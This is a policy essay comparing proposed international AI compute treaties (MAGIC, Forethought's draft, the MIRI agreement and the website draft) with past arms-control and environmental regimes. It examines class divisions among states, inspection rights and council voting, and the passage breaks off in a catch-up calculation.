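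The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2025) gave exporters 120 days to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule. On May 13, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule. It said the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* reports that the withdrawal opened up AI collaboration with countries the rule would have restricted.

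Because exporters never had to follow the main provisions, nobody knows whether the country limits would have held. The episode is better evidence of how long a unilateral list lasts, since one administration wrote it without needing anyone's consent and the next abandoned it in four months. A treaty would be harder to cancel, but India and Poland would have had to sign it first, and they had little apparent reason to accept a place in the middle tier.

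### An exemption for one joint project

A treaty could avoid choosing which states get special rights by giving those rights to an institution instead. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an international facility that would be the only place in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. The facility would eventually work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the paper loosely associates with systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

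Everywhere else, signatories would ban training runs above a compute limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10^24 FLOP. Governments would order cloud providers to block larger runs within their jurisdictions and would verify one another's enforcement. To keep the ban working as chips got cheaper, members would restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment to non-signatories and to signatories that broke the rules.

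The training limit would therefore apply equally to a company in California and a university in Kenya. MAGIC would be exempt, and its researchers would start by experimenting with models at the level of GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train by the figure Belfield uses, or 20 times the suggested cap. They would move to more capable models only if they could show that the existing ones were safe.

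The facility would reintroduce inequality between states. Hausenloy and colleagues want broad participation in the ban but narrow participation in the most advanced research. Research staff would need expertise and have to pass security checks, with international representation "as possible". The facility would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers in signatory countries. Most members would give up large-scale training and receive the results that MAGIC considered safe to release.

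This could still be a good bargain for a country with no frontier program. It would give up training runs it could not afford and gain some influence over a technology that a few companies now control. The United States and China would give up far more. The proposal names them as possible champions of the project and Singapore as a possible neutral site, but it deliberately sets aside whether any of this is politically feasible. It also includes no voting rule or method for appointing the facility's leadership, so it is impossible to tell whether the privilege would belong to all members or only to the two or three with the most researchers and money.

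*Taking control* (2023) combines MAGIC with a global compute cap and also has MAGIC prevent other actors from illegally developing advanced AI. MAGIC, the only laboratory exempt from the cap, would therefore help enforce it on everyone else. The nuclear regime, by contrast, separates these roles, since the IAEA inspects facilities run by others and has no weapons program.

Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, sorts states into explicit classes in its draft *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The proposed project is modeled on Intelsat, the organization governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The draft names nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries could join later by buying a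 stake. Those that stayed out would be either "in good standing" or excluded from all AI-related trade.

Members would need the organization's approval to train a model above 10^27 FLOP, and a non-member that did so without permission would lose its good standing. The threshold is twice the size of the largest known run, so probably no country would start out in violation. A non-member in good standing would receive a share of the profits, access to some of the project's models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate its sovereignty. The right to buy frontier chips is listed only as a benefit of membership, so a country that obeyed the training rule would still have to invest in the project to get the chips.

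Forethought concedes that the group of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population. It argues that a small group might still be the only feasible way to get meaningful international control, and that the alternative is a single country making all the decisions. This gives states a reason to prefer the project to American control, but it is a weaker reason for Brazil or Nigeria to accept that New Zealand should be a founder when they are not.

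### Rules for drawing the line

Any treaty that divides states into classes needs a rule for assigning each state to one. The NPT uses its 1967 cut-off date, and the two drafts that name founders or allies use a list. Older treaties use several other methods.

The 1992 UN climate convention places heavier commitments on the industrialized countries listed in its Annex I. A country can join the list only if it agrees to. Malta and Cyprus asked to join, while Qatar and the United Arab Emirates have stayed off even though they have become richer than many countries on it.

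The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, uses a measured quantity to decide which developing countries get more time. Under Article 5, a developing country could delay its cuts by ten years if it consumed less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person each year. A country could qualify at any time until 1999, and it had to stay below the limit to use the delay. Once the delay ended, it faced the same kind of cuts as other countries.

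A limit per person would be a poor fit for AI, because the danger from a training run depends on its total compute, regardless of the country's population. Suppose one country has 10 million people and 100,000 H100-equivalents, and another has 1.4 billion people and a million H100-equivalents. The small country has ten chips per thousand people, and the large one has fewer than one. A limit per person would give the heavier duties to the small country, even though the large one could carry out a training run ten times the size.

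The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans chemical weapons for every member. It also requires members that possess them to declare their stocks, destroy them under inspection and pay for both the destruction and its verification. Eight members declared stockpiles, and the United States finished destroying the last of these in July 2023. Each state stopped being classed as a possessor when it completed these extra duties, so members did not need to vote on reclassifying it.

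An AI treaty could base duties on possession to cover the older models that the MIRI agreement lets their owners keep. A state whose companies held models above the cap might have to declare them, protect them from theft and let inspectors check how the owners used them. The state could end these duties by having the models deleted. Other states would find this harder to verify than the destruction of nerve gas, which inspectors can watch, because a developer could delete a model and keep a copy.

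The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a separate limit on each country's battleships and battlecruisers: 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. Forethought's draft would similarly divide the joint project's computing power, with half in the United States and half in the territory of the other founders. Ratios can reflect differences in power more finely than two classes can, but they also let every government see exactly how much less it is getting than its rivals.

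The table shows how these rules apply to a Gulf state with American data centers, two chip suppliers, and a state that builds large clusters after joining.

| Sorting rule | Gulf host | Taiwan and the Netherlands | State that grows after joining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cut-off date (NPT) | Leading only if frontier training took place there before the date | Non-leading, unless supplying chips counts | Remains non-leading permanently |
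| List of names (climate convention) | Wherever negotiators put it | Could end up in different classes | Stays in its class until the list changes |
| Measured quantity (Montreal Protocol) | Leading if the measure covers all chips on its territory | Probably non-leading if the measure is training compute | Changes class on passing the number |
| Possession (Chemical Weapons Convention) | Depends on whether the host or the owner counts as possessor | Extra duties only if chip factories or their machinery count | Takes on extra duties, or breaks the treaty if it bans new acquisition |
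| Negotiated ratio (Washington Naval Treaty) | Gets a share or counts toward the American one | Can bargain with their control of supply | Keeps its old share until members renegotiate |

### A Gulf state with American data centers

In May 2025, OpenAI and several partners announced Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster in Abu Dhabi. If a frontier model were trained there, the United Arab Emirates would become a leading state under a definition based on location, even though an American company designed and owned the model.

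A rule based only on territory would make the Emirates responsible for training that Emirati officials might not understand or control. A rule based on the developer's nationality would instead require the US government to enforce the treaty in another country. The AI Diffusion Rule came closer to a nationality rule, since it would have counted an approved American company's chips in Abu Dhabi toward the company's 7% allowance instead of the national limit of 50,000. Two identical data centers in the city could therefore have faced different limits because they had different owners.

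The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more practical precedent. It makes members responsible for chemical weapons they own and for those on their territory. Under its special rule for weapons that one country abandoned in another, Japan pays to destroy the munitions its army left in China during the Second World War, while China provides access and cooperates with the work. An AI treaty could split responsibility similarly. If an American company trained a model on chips in the Emirates, the United States would be responsible for the model, and the Emirates would have to admit inspectors and report who was using the chips.

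This division would also reduce the incentive to move training abroad. If duties depended only on the host country, an American company could put its largest runs in a country with lighter duties. Belfield calls such an unregulated location a "compute haven". Under a split rule, the home state would keep its duties even if the company moved its chips abroad, although the company could still try to move its legal headquarters.

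Forethought's plan would have another drawback for the Emirates, which could buy a stake and become a member but could not host any of the project's own computing power, because the draft puts all of it in founding countries. Gulf governments have offered land, energy and money because they want to host frontier AI.

### Taiwan and the Netherlands

The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. But companies train the largest models elsewhere, so a treaty that sorted states only by training compute would give Taiwan and the Netherlands the light duties of non-leading states. The treaty would still depend on both to keep chips and machines away from countries that broke the rules.

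A separate duty for suppliers would fit their position better than classifying them as leading states. The NPT already has one in Article III, which applies to any member that exports nuclear material, whether or not it has nuclear weapons. A similar article in an AI treaty could require exporters to report sales and refuse buyers not covered by the safeguards. It would also apply to Japanese and South Korean suppliers, and to any country that entered the industry later, starting with its first export.

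Taiwan poses a further problem that measuring chips cannot solve, because most governments do not recognize it as a state and China would object to its joining a treaty as one. Among the drafts that name countries, Belfield includes Taiwan with the allies that might take part in the US-led project, whereas Forethought leaves it out of the founders to make Chinese participation more likely. Under Forethought's draft, Taiwan could still apply to join later as Chinese Taipei. The same draft makes the Netherlands a founder because of its importance to the chip supply chain, although Taiwan is at least as important to that chain.

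The IAEA inspects nuclear facilities in Taiwan under an agreement that also involves the United States, although Taiwan is not a member of the agency. A compute treaty could use a similar arrangement for TSMC's factories. This would establish who inspects the chips, but Taiwan would have no vote on the rules it was enforcing.

### Moving from one class to another

The choice of sorting rule matters more each year a treaty is in force, as AI advances. Suppose a country joins with 1,000 H100s. At 40% utilization, its chips would take eight years to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so a class boundary at that level would have no practical effect on it. If members then lowered the boundary threefold each year to keep up with better algorithms, it would stand at about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP after three years. The same 1,000 chips could reach that in three and a half months, so the country could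 enter the leading class without buying any more chips.

Whether the threshold for counting as a leading state should fall over time depends on its purpose. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower theirs. Belfield describes domestic thresholds that governments intend to raise so that they continue to cover only a few frontier models. Lowering a treaty's threshold would gradually bring more countries into the leading class. Raising it would keep that class small, but a country could then train models more capable than those that first worried the drafters and still not count as leading.

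If leading states have heavier duties, countries near the boundary will have reasons to stay below it. They might divide their chips among several companies, rent computing power abroad or report less than they have. A large jump in duties at one threshold would strengthen these incentives. A treaty could instead add duties in steps, requiring reporting at a low level of capacity and inspections at a higher one, with budget contributions rising with total capacity. A government would then gain relatively little by stopping just short of any one step.

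States that choose their own class can also keep a favorable one for a long time. World Trade Organization members declare for themselves whether they are developing countries. China announced in September 2025 that it would no longer seek new special treatment in the organization's negotiations, but it kept its developing-country status. The World Internet Conference cites the trade system as a model for sharing responsibility in AI. A treaty that copied self-declaration could let China, the second-largest AI power, join in the class with lighter duties.

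When the upper class of states has privileges, other states have a reason to try to join it. A future cut-off date would reward a country for finishing a large training run before that date. The Secure Chips Agreement has a better incentive, because a state gets access to chips by adopting safeguards and gains nothing by rushing to train a model. This incentive depends on outsiders believing that the test is fair and that they can pass it. Forethought's proposal requires a two-thirds vote to decide whether a non-member is in good standing. The United States would have 52% of the voting shares, so it could block any change in a country's standing, even if that country had met every technical condition.

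Under fixed ratios, a rising state can raise its limit only by renegotiating the treaty. Japan accepted a smaller share of battleships in 1922 partly because the naval treaty also froze fortifications on many Pacific islands, which made Japan harder to attack. By the 1930s its government wanted parity, so it gave notice in December 1934 that it would withdraw, and it was free of the limits two years later. A country whose share of the world's AI chips doubled after it joined a ratio treaty would have a similar complaint, and that doubling might take only a few years.

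The Montreal Protocol avoided a permanent division between countries by giving developing countries a fixed grace period. An AI treaty could do the same for monitoring, for example by giving states with few chips ten years to set up a full registry while the leading states opened their data centers to inspection immediately. Such a delay would be much harder to build into a training cap, because for ten years the states with the delay could lawfully train models that the leading states had promised not to train.

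## Who is inspected, who inspects and who decides

A treaty can set one training limit for every member and still treat members differently in its rules on inspection and voting. The two drafts connected with MIRI have the same training cap and monitoring threshold but differ in who enforces them. The MIRI agreement by Scher and colleagues gives most of the power to the American and Chinese governments. The draft on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* website, which came out slightly earlier, gives it to an international agency in which every member has a vote.

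### One training run under two treaties

Suppose a laboratory in Kenya wants to train a new Swahili language model with 10^23 FLOP. This is a tenth of the cap, so both drafts permit the run in principle. It is also ten times the monitoring threshold, so the laboratory needs approval. The laboratory owns 64 H100s, worth about $2 million at 2025 prices. At 40% use, they would finish the run in about six and a half weeks.

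Because the laboratory has more than 16 chips, it must keep them in a declared facility, and Kenya would have to list them in a register that it updated at least every 90 days. Scher and colleagues would let data centers with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents stay where they are, with monitoring equipment added. They would move clusters of fewer than 1,000 into larger secure facilities, which the owners would then use remotely. The same rule could therefore require the Kenyan laboratory to move its servers while letting a giant American data center stay in place.

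Under the MIRI agreement, the laboratory then reports the run to the Coalition Technical Body, the treaty's technical agency, and gives it access to all the training code and data. An American inspector and a Chinese inspector visit the facility and check that the code uses only approved training methods. Both must approve the run in writing before it starts, and either can refuse or demand changes. Article IV sets no deadline for their answer and does not list acceptable reasons for refusing. Kenya could take a refusal to the treaty's Executive Council, but the council's only initial members are the United States and China.

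During the run, the technical body can ask for copies of the model and order a pause. It must also pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. The agreement gives trade secrets some protection. Inspectors may not take away data or storage devices, and Article XIII bars members from accessing models they did not train unless the owner agrees. But if the technical body holds a copy of the finished Swahili model, the rule on unfiltered sharing seems to entitle both governments to it. The agreement does not settle which article takes priority.

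American and Chinese companies would go through the same procedure. A company in California would need a Chinese official's signature, an extraordinary concession for Washington. But the United States and China would each have leverage over the other, while Kenya would depend on both and have no leverage over either.

The website draft requires the laboratory to send its report to a new International Superintelligence Agency. If the agency doesn't respond within 30 days, that counts as consent. The agency could still stall the run, because it can extend the period any number of times, but Kenya could appeal to the agency's director or its 15-member council. The agency keeps information about declared runs confidential unless it finds a violation, in which case it informs every member. Officially, at least, the United States and China would learn no more about the Swahili model than any other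 government.

Consent by silence is less safe than requiring a signature before training can start, as the MIRI agreement does, because an overworked agency might let a dangerous run go ahead without reading the file. For a run of this size, though, the extra protection may be small. Scher and colleagues set their cap below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms. By their reasoning, the main thing to look for in a run a tenth the size of the cap is a new training method that uses compute more efficiently, and competent inspectors from any country could check for that.

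### Two constitutions

The drafts differ as much in how they make rules as in how they approve training runs.

| Question | MIRI agreement | Website draft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who sits on the council? | The United States and China at first | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members |
| How does it decide? | By consensus, and each member can veto the technical body | By majority, with two-thirds for a few decisions |
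| Where do all members meet? | At a review conference every three years | At a conference at least once a year, with one vote per country |
| Who can order a challenge inspection? | Both council members together | A majority of the council |
| Who can change a threshold for good? | The technical body, unless either council member objects | A majority of the council |
| Who can amend the treaty? | The council | All members, with no votes against |
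| Who pays? | The council members | All members, on a scale derived from the UN's |

The five permanent members in the website draft are the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states, but they have no vetoes, unlike on the Security Council. The yearly conference elects the other ten members for two-year terms, with seats spread fairly among regions, and adopts the budget. With all 15 members present, a majority is eight, so the ten elected members could outvote the five permanent ones. They could also reach the two-thirds needed to appoint the agency's head or exempt an activity from the training limits. The United States could therefore have to accept a lower cap that it had voted against, which is a strong reason for it not to sign.

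Countries other than the United States and China have very little formal power in the MIRI agreement. The council can invite some of them to its discussions and show them sensitive information, but they cannot vote. They can recommend amendments, which the council can ignore. Each member country sends a representative to the division that defines restricted research, but either council member can veto the division's decisions. A member country that wanted to buy machines for making AI chips would need the consent of both the United States and China.

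An amendment to the MIRI agreement takes effect once the United States and China agree on it. This is harsher than the NPT, where the five nuclear-weapon states can block an amendment but cannot impose one, because an amendment binds only the members that ratify it. A country that disliked an amendment to the MIRI agreement could leave on 12 months' notice, but in that time it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. By leaving, South Korea would lose much of its semiconductor industry. The website draft has almost the same exit terms, but any country could block an amendment, so none would have to leave because of one.

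Thresholds are easier to change than the treaty text. In both drafts, the head of the technical agency can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be a security risk, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. In the MIRI agreement, either the United States or China can prevent the change from becoming permanent. In the website draft, the council has 24 hours to look for consensus and then takes a majority vote. Ten members make a quorum, so six votes could lower the cap.

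Kenya's veto over amendments in the website draft therefore protects it less than it appears to. Kenya could stop the other members from rewriting the article on training, but six governments could lower the limit in that article enough to outlaw the Swahili model. Kenya could at least vote against those governments at the next council election, while the MIRI agreement has no such elections.

Poor countries would pay less under the MIRI agreement than under the website draft, because the MIRI agreement charges only council members. The UN's scale runs from 0.001% of the budget for the poorest members to 22% for the United States. If the website draft's agency copied those limits and cost $500 million a year, the United States would pay $110 million and the poorest members $5,000 each. Those members would also get a vote on how the agency spent its budget, whereas under the MIRI agreement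 they would pay nothing and have no say in the spending.

### Inspections on suspicion

A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where someone suspects a hidden violation. Both drafts give the host country 24 hours to let inspectors in. Any member can request an inspection, but the MIRI agreement requires the council's consensus to approve it, so the United States or China could block an inspection of a data center on its own territory, while a country like Kenya could not.

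Scher and colleagues model this procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but the convention's default is nearly the opposite. Its challenge inspections go ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop them. The website draft is closer to the convention, because a government can't block an inspection of itself that a majority wants. The precedent is weaker than it sounds, though, because no member has ever requested a challenge inspection.

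The American and Chinese vetoes would matter less for the two countries' checks on each other, because each would also run its own verification effort using its intelligence agencies and everything the technical body collects. Other countries could find out less about those two. A government that suspected an American project would need its own satellites or informants, and then American consent to an inspection.

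Both drafts also limit challenge inspections to 20 a year in any one country. The limit is the same for every country but gives large ones more protection. In a year, inspectors could visit every data center in a country that has 20, but only a small fraction of those in the United States.

The same problem comes up after the use of force. Both drafts allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb a project that is trying to build superintelligence, and the council reviews whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. If the United States carried out the attack, a finding against it would presumably need American consent under the MIRI agreement, while a majority of the council could condemn it under the website draft.

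### Where the inspectors would work

Most routine inspections would take place in the leading states, because most of the chips are there. Both drafts require continuous on-site verification at every declared cluster. This might involve resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and reruns of some computing jobs to check that the operator described them accurately. If the technical agency could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

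Under Article VII of the MIRI agreement, inspections would vary by facility. Sites where companies used to train frontier models might get closer monitoring. Sites that are sensitive for national security, such as military and intelligence data centers, might get more automated checks and fewer visits by foreigners. Scher and colleagues admit that different procedures could weaken support for the agreement if countries see them as unfair. The leading states probably have most of the data centers that would qualify for this gentler treatment, and they also have some of the best places to hide a prohibited run.

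Two other powers in the MIRI agreement would also apply in countries with few chips. American and Chinese officials could interview AI researchers anywhere in the coalition, although the researcher's own government could watch for misconduct. The technical body could also require devices that let the council disable chips remotely if it could not verify compliance. Because the council has only two members, the United States and China could together switch off a third country's data center. The website draft leaves the interviews to its agency and gives its council no equivalent shutdown power.

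The NPT requires only non-nuclear-weapon states to accept safeguards inspections. The five nuclear-weapon states have signed voluntary offer agreements, which let the IAEA inspect a selection of the facilities each government offers. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the agency's conclusion for these countries covers only the selected facilities, and that the governments can withdraw material from safeguards. The countries with the largest nuclear programs can therefore keep inspectors away from their weapons work.

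The AI drafts would send inspectors mainly to the states with the largest programs, and in this respect they are much fairer to non-leading states than the NPT. The MIRI agreement would also give those large states control over the inspections. Under the NPT, the states that are inspected most do not control the inspections.

### Lighter checks for countries with few chips

The IAEA has another class of state relevant to a compute treaty, countries with little or no nuclear material. These countries can sign a small quantities protocol, which suspends most of the detailed provisions of a full safeguards agreement, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Inventory of International Nonproliferation Organizations and Regimes* (2024). A country with less than ten tonnes of natural uranium and no reactor, for example, would have little for inspectors to look at. In June 2025, 86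 countries had a revised version of the protocol and 13 still had the original, by the IAEA's count.

The original 1974 version turned out to be too lenient. A country did not have to give the agency an initial list of its nuclear material, and it could build most of a reactor before reporting it. The agency's board tightened the text in 2005, but existing protocols changed only if the country agreed. In 2024, the IAEA could draw conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards. The other 15 all had the original protocol. The IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, has asked the 13 states that still have it to amend or cancel it, according to an IAEA statement.

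A country can outgrow its class. Saudi Arabia, for example, kept the original protocol while building its first research reactor and gave it up only at the end of 2024. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* recommends that states cancel the protocol once they no longer meet its criteria. Under the original text, though, outsiders depend heavily on the state itself to report that it no longer qualifies.

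A compute treaty could have a similar protocol for countries with, say, fewer than 100 H100-equivalents in large clusters. Scher and colleagues estimate that 100 H100s would need about 117 days to reach the cap, so inspectors who visited every two months could catch a prohibited run about halfway through. These visits could not enforce the monitoring threshold, because the same chips would pass it in just over a day. The Kenyan laboratory, with its 64 chips, would therefore still need approval for its model, but it might not need permanent foreign inspectors.

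A hidden project might move to wherever the checks were lightest. MIRI warns that members of its agreement might secretly move research to unmonitored countries outside it, and a lightly monitored member would be attractive for the same reason. A country can build up a prohibited AI program much faster than a nuclear one. A thousand H100s could reach the cap within a month, and they would fit into 125 standard servers weighing about 16 tonnes, which one cargo plane could carry.

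Inspectors might also have trouble finding a cluster of that size. Scher and colleagues expect satellites to be very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000 and no help at 100. For smaller clusters, they would rely more on sales records, informants and monitoring of the black market. They also estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China, so a secret project of 1,000 chips would need 1% of the lower figure.

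A treaty can still include lighter checks, but this affects which ones it can safely relax. Both drafts already require 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and a country with few chips could keep that duty with little effort. It would also have to keep admitting challenge inspectors within 24 hours. A treaty could safely give it more help and more time with paperwork. Both drafts give every country 120 days to find and register all its large clusters, even though Scher and colleagues' timetable allows up to two years for tracking down those with 16 to 100 chips. A small government might break the treaty only because it had too few officials to search.

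MIRI expects small countries to hesitate over these costs, which are large relative to their economies, especially since many have little intelligence capacity. It proposes that the founding members do much of the early monitoring and that richer members share costs and provide technical help. That would spare small countries much of the expense, but it would also make them more dependent on American and Chinese information about what was happening on their own territory.

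### Whether two governments should run the treaty

Scher and colleagues give their council only two initial members because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. In the conference version, they add that a treaty is quicker to change when fewer governments have to agree. They also think that neither country would trust an international agency to detect cheating by the other. If each ran its own checks, both would get the assurance they need and give up as little independence as possible.

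These are good reasons for giving the two countries a large role. If the website draft's majority votes kept either of them out, the treaty would have a fairer constitution but could not stop the leading developers. American and Chinese inspectors at each other's data centers could make the agreement far more credible to both governments than a promise from a new agency with no track record.

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) also justifies the agreement by comparing it to military alliances between rivals. Britain and the United States fought alongside the Soviet Union because Nazi Germany was a greater danger than their quarrels. On this view, the United States and China would lead a common defense and would also give up superintelligence themselves, unlike the nuclear-weapon states, which kept their bombs.

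The comparison is less reassuring about how long the arrangement would last. According to the essay, coalitions can be expected to end when the threat does, but the MIRI agreement has no end date and might last for decades. Emergency powers can outlast the emergency, as when the main Allies of the Second World War gave themselves permanent seats on the Security Council in 1945; those five seats still exist. Scher and colleagues expect that their proposed council may add countries with significant power or leverage over AI, perhaps including major chip suppliers. But existing members would control admission, and MIRI's later summary describes the council as "initially and perhaps ultimately" the United States and China.

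Speed is also a weaker argument than it seems for leaving decisions to two governments. They can act quickly when they agree, but nobody else can break the tie when they don't. If China refused for two years to approve a lower cap, the old cap would become less restrictive as algorithms improved, and an emergency cut by the head of the technical body would lapse after 30 days. A 15-member council voting by majority would take longer to assemble but would be much less likely to deadlock.

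Scher and colleagues think consensus protects against pressure to weaken the rules. It works well if only one of the two governments wants to weaken them. But both countries have large AI industries that would profit from a higher cap. If both governments gave in to industry pressure, every other member would face the added danger. This is a serious flaw in a treaty whose main premise is that superintelligence built anywhere threatens everyone.

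The power to refuse training runs is harder still to justify, because it covers matters unrelated to the balance between Washington and Beijing. China could hold up Japanese models during a territorial dispute, and the United States could do the same to a country it was threatening with tariffs, without either having to give a reason. The drafters could avoid this by having the technical body decide on smaller runs, with a deadline and published grounds for refusal. The two countries could still keep their role in setting the cap.

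Scher and colleagues write that their council emulates the IAEA board, which governs nuclear inspections. That precedent also points toward wider membership, because the board has 35 members and no vetoes. The 15-seat council in the website draft resembles it far more closely than theirs does.

A compromise could require a majority of a larger council, including both the United States and China, to raise the cap, and a majority including at least one of them to lower it. Other countries could then stop the two powers from loosening the rules together, and neither power alone could block a tighter limit. It is far from clear that either would sign a treaty that let the other, with enough support, lower the cap against its wishes.

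## The case for concentrating duties on a few compute-rich states

A treaty could leave most of the world alone. It would put training limits and inspections on the United States, China and perhaps a few others, and ask nothing of a country like Kenya until it had enough chips to matter. The argument for this has three steps:

1. Training frontier AI takes more compute than all but a few states have.
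2. A few governments can agree on limits, and check them, sooner than 190 can.
3. So binding those few removes most of the danger, and does it quickly.

The third step also depends on an unstated assumption that the states left out will stay too far behind to matter for as long as the world needs the limits. The first premise is mostly true, the second is weaker than it looks, and the unstated assumption would probably fail within a few years.

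### Where the compute and the models are

Epoch AI's 2025 survey of large AI clusters found about 75% of their computing power in the United States and about 15% in China. The survey covered perhaps 10 to 20% of the world total, so the exact shares are uncertain. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* shows a similar pattern for models, with 40 notable ones from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from Europe. A count of frontier models alone, a narrower category, would probably be more lopsided.

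Belfield argues that international rules for frontier AI can also focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies in the world. In 2024, Belfield expected rising costs to keep that number low, projecting that a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP, about 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's, might be possible by 2030. Such a run would need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. Belfield adds that the case would be much weaker if scaling laws began to fail, algorithms improved significantly, or developers learned to spread training across many sites.

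These figures support the first premise as a claim about shares, but a training run depends on an absolute number of chips. Epoch AI estimated the world's stock at over 15 million H100-equivalents around the end of 2025. If a tenth of those were outside the United States and China, the other countries had about 1.5 million. A three-month run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500, so that would be enough for around 45 such runs at once. Most of these chips are scattered among many owners who use them for other things, and they would be hard to gather into a few large clusters. Still, the number is large, and Scher and colleagues argue that the risk from chips that escape monitoring depends on their absolute number rather than their share of the total.

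The premise that only a few states could break a treaty also depends on where the treaty sets its compute threshold. Several governments have moved toward about 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for extra scrutiny, including South Korea in its AI law and China in a national standards framework, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion piece published by the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. Few states have a developer that can afford a training run of that size. MIRI's proposed cap is a hundred times lower, and dozens of countries could reach it, so a treaty with that cap can't rely on this premise.

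Chip production is even more concentrated than training, but in different countries. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, whereas each sensitive nuclear good under export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The industry depends on Taiwan's factories, Dutch lithography machines, and the South Korean companies that make most of the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. China also produces AI chips, but fewer and less advanced ones.

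A treaty that bound only the leading states would leave out Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea, and it might help other countries buy more chips. If American and Chinese companies had to stop their largest training runs, they would probably order fewer new chips, and manufacturers would look for customers elsewhere.

### What two governments have agreed

Having fewer parties should make a treaty easier to negotiate, but it doesn't always make the process quick. The START talks involved only the United States and the Soviet Union, yet they opened in 1982 and didn't produce a treaty until 1991. Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987 after less than a year of formal negotiation. The main parties' desire for an agreement seems to matter more than the number of parties.

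A treaty covering only the United States and China would be easier to verify in one respect, because inspectors could reach most of the world's AI chips by dealing with two governments. But they would learn little about clusters in other countries, including any that American or Chinese companies had rented.

The American and Chinese governments talked about AI repeatedly in 2026. In May, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that they would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors (GCSP). On September 20, he proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents. The system was meant for incidents that threaten national security, and Bessent wanted more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). The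 negotiators kept chip export controls out of the discussion (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*).

Chinese President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to the United States from September 23 to 25. The official Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has one item on AI, an agreement to hold a dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange in November, and to open a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

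By November the planned dialogue had grown to include sharing methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, their third summit of the year. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and discussed superintelligence without defining it, and that Washington had tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China just before the summit. The disputes over AI chips and export controls were still open after the meeting, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

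A day later, Bessent said the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). By the end of the month, neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

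The announced results are real progress for two governments that were barely discussing the subject a few years ago, but they fall far short of a treaty on compute. None includes a training cap, a monitoring threshold or an inspection. Such a treaty would also have to count chips, the subject the two sides find hardest to discuss.

The announced results also include no AI duties for other countries. The protocol Bessent described in May comes closest, since keeping models away from rogue actors might eventually require other governments to guard them too, but its stated targets were terrorists and similar groups. The two governments are willing to set terms for third countries, and in the same September list they agreed that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons. They may have left out other countries' AI programs because they are not yet worried about any.

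### How quickly others could catch up

Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) cites an estimate that the United States is only about seven months ahead of China, close to the six months that Scher and colleagues use. A treaty that bound only the United States would therefore achieve very little.

A deal between the two countries would last longer, perhaps the couple of years that Scher and colleagues expect the next-closest developer to need. This is their estimate of when a third country might catch up with the two leaders, and they base it on a comparison of existing models, with no detailed forecast. The danger they fear would come some time after that, and they say nobody knows how long it would take to get from today's frontier to superintelligence.

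A simple calculation gives a sense of the range. Suppose the United States and China stop at 10^26 FLOP, and a developer elsewhere can manage only 10^24, a hundredth as much. If the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year, the developer has to wait until the accumulated fall reaches a hundredfold:

years = ln(100) ÷ ln(3) ≈ 4.2

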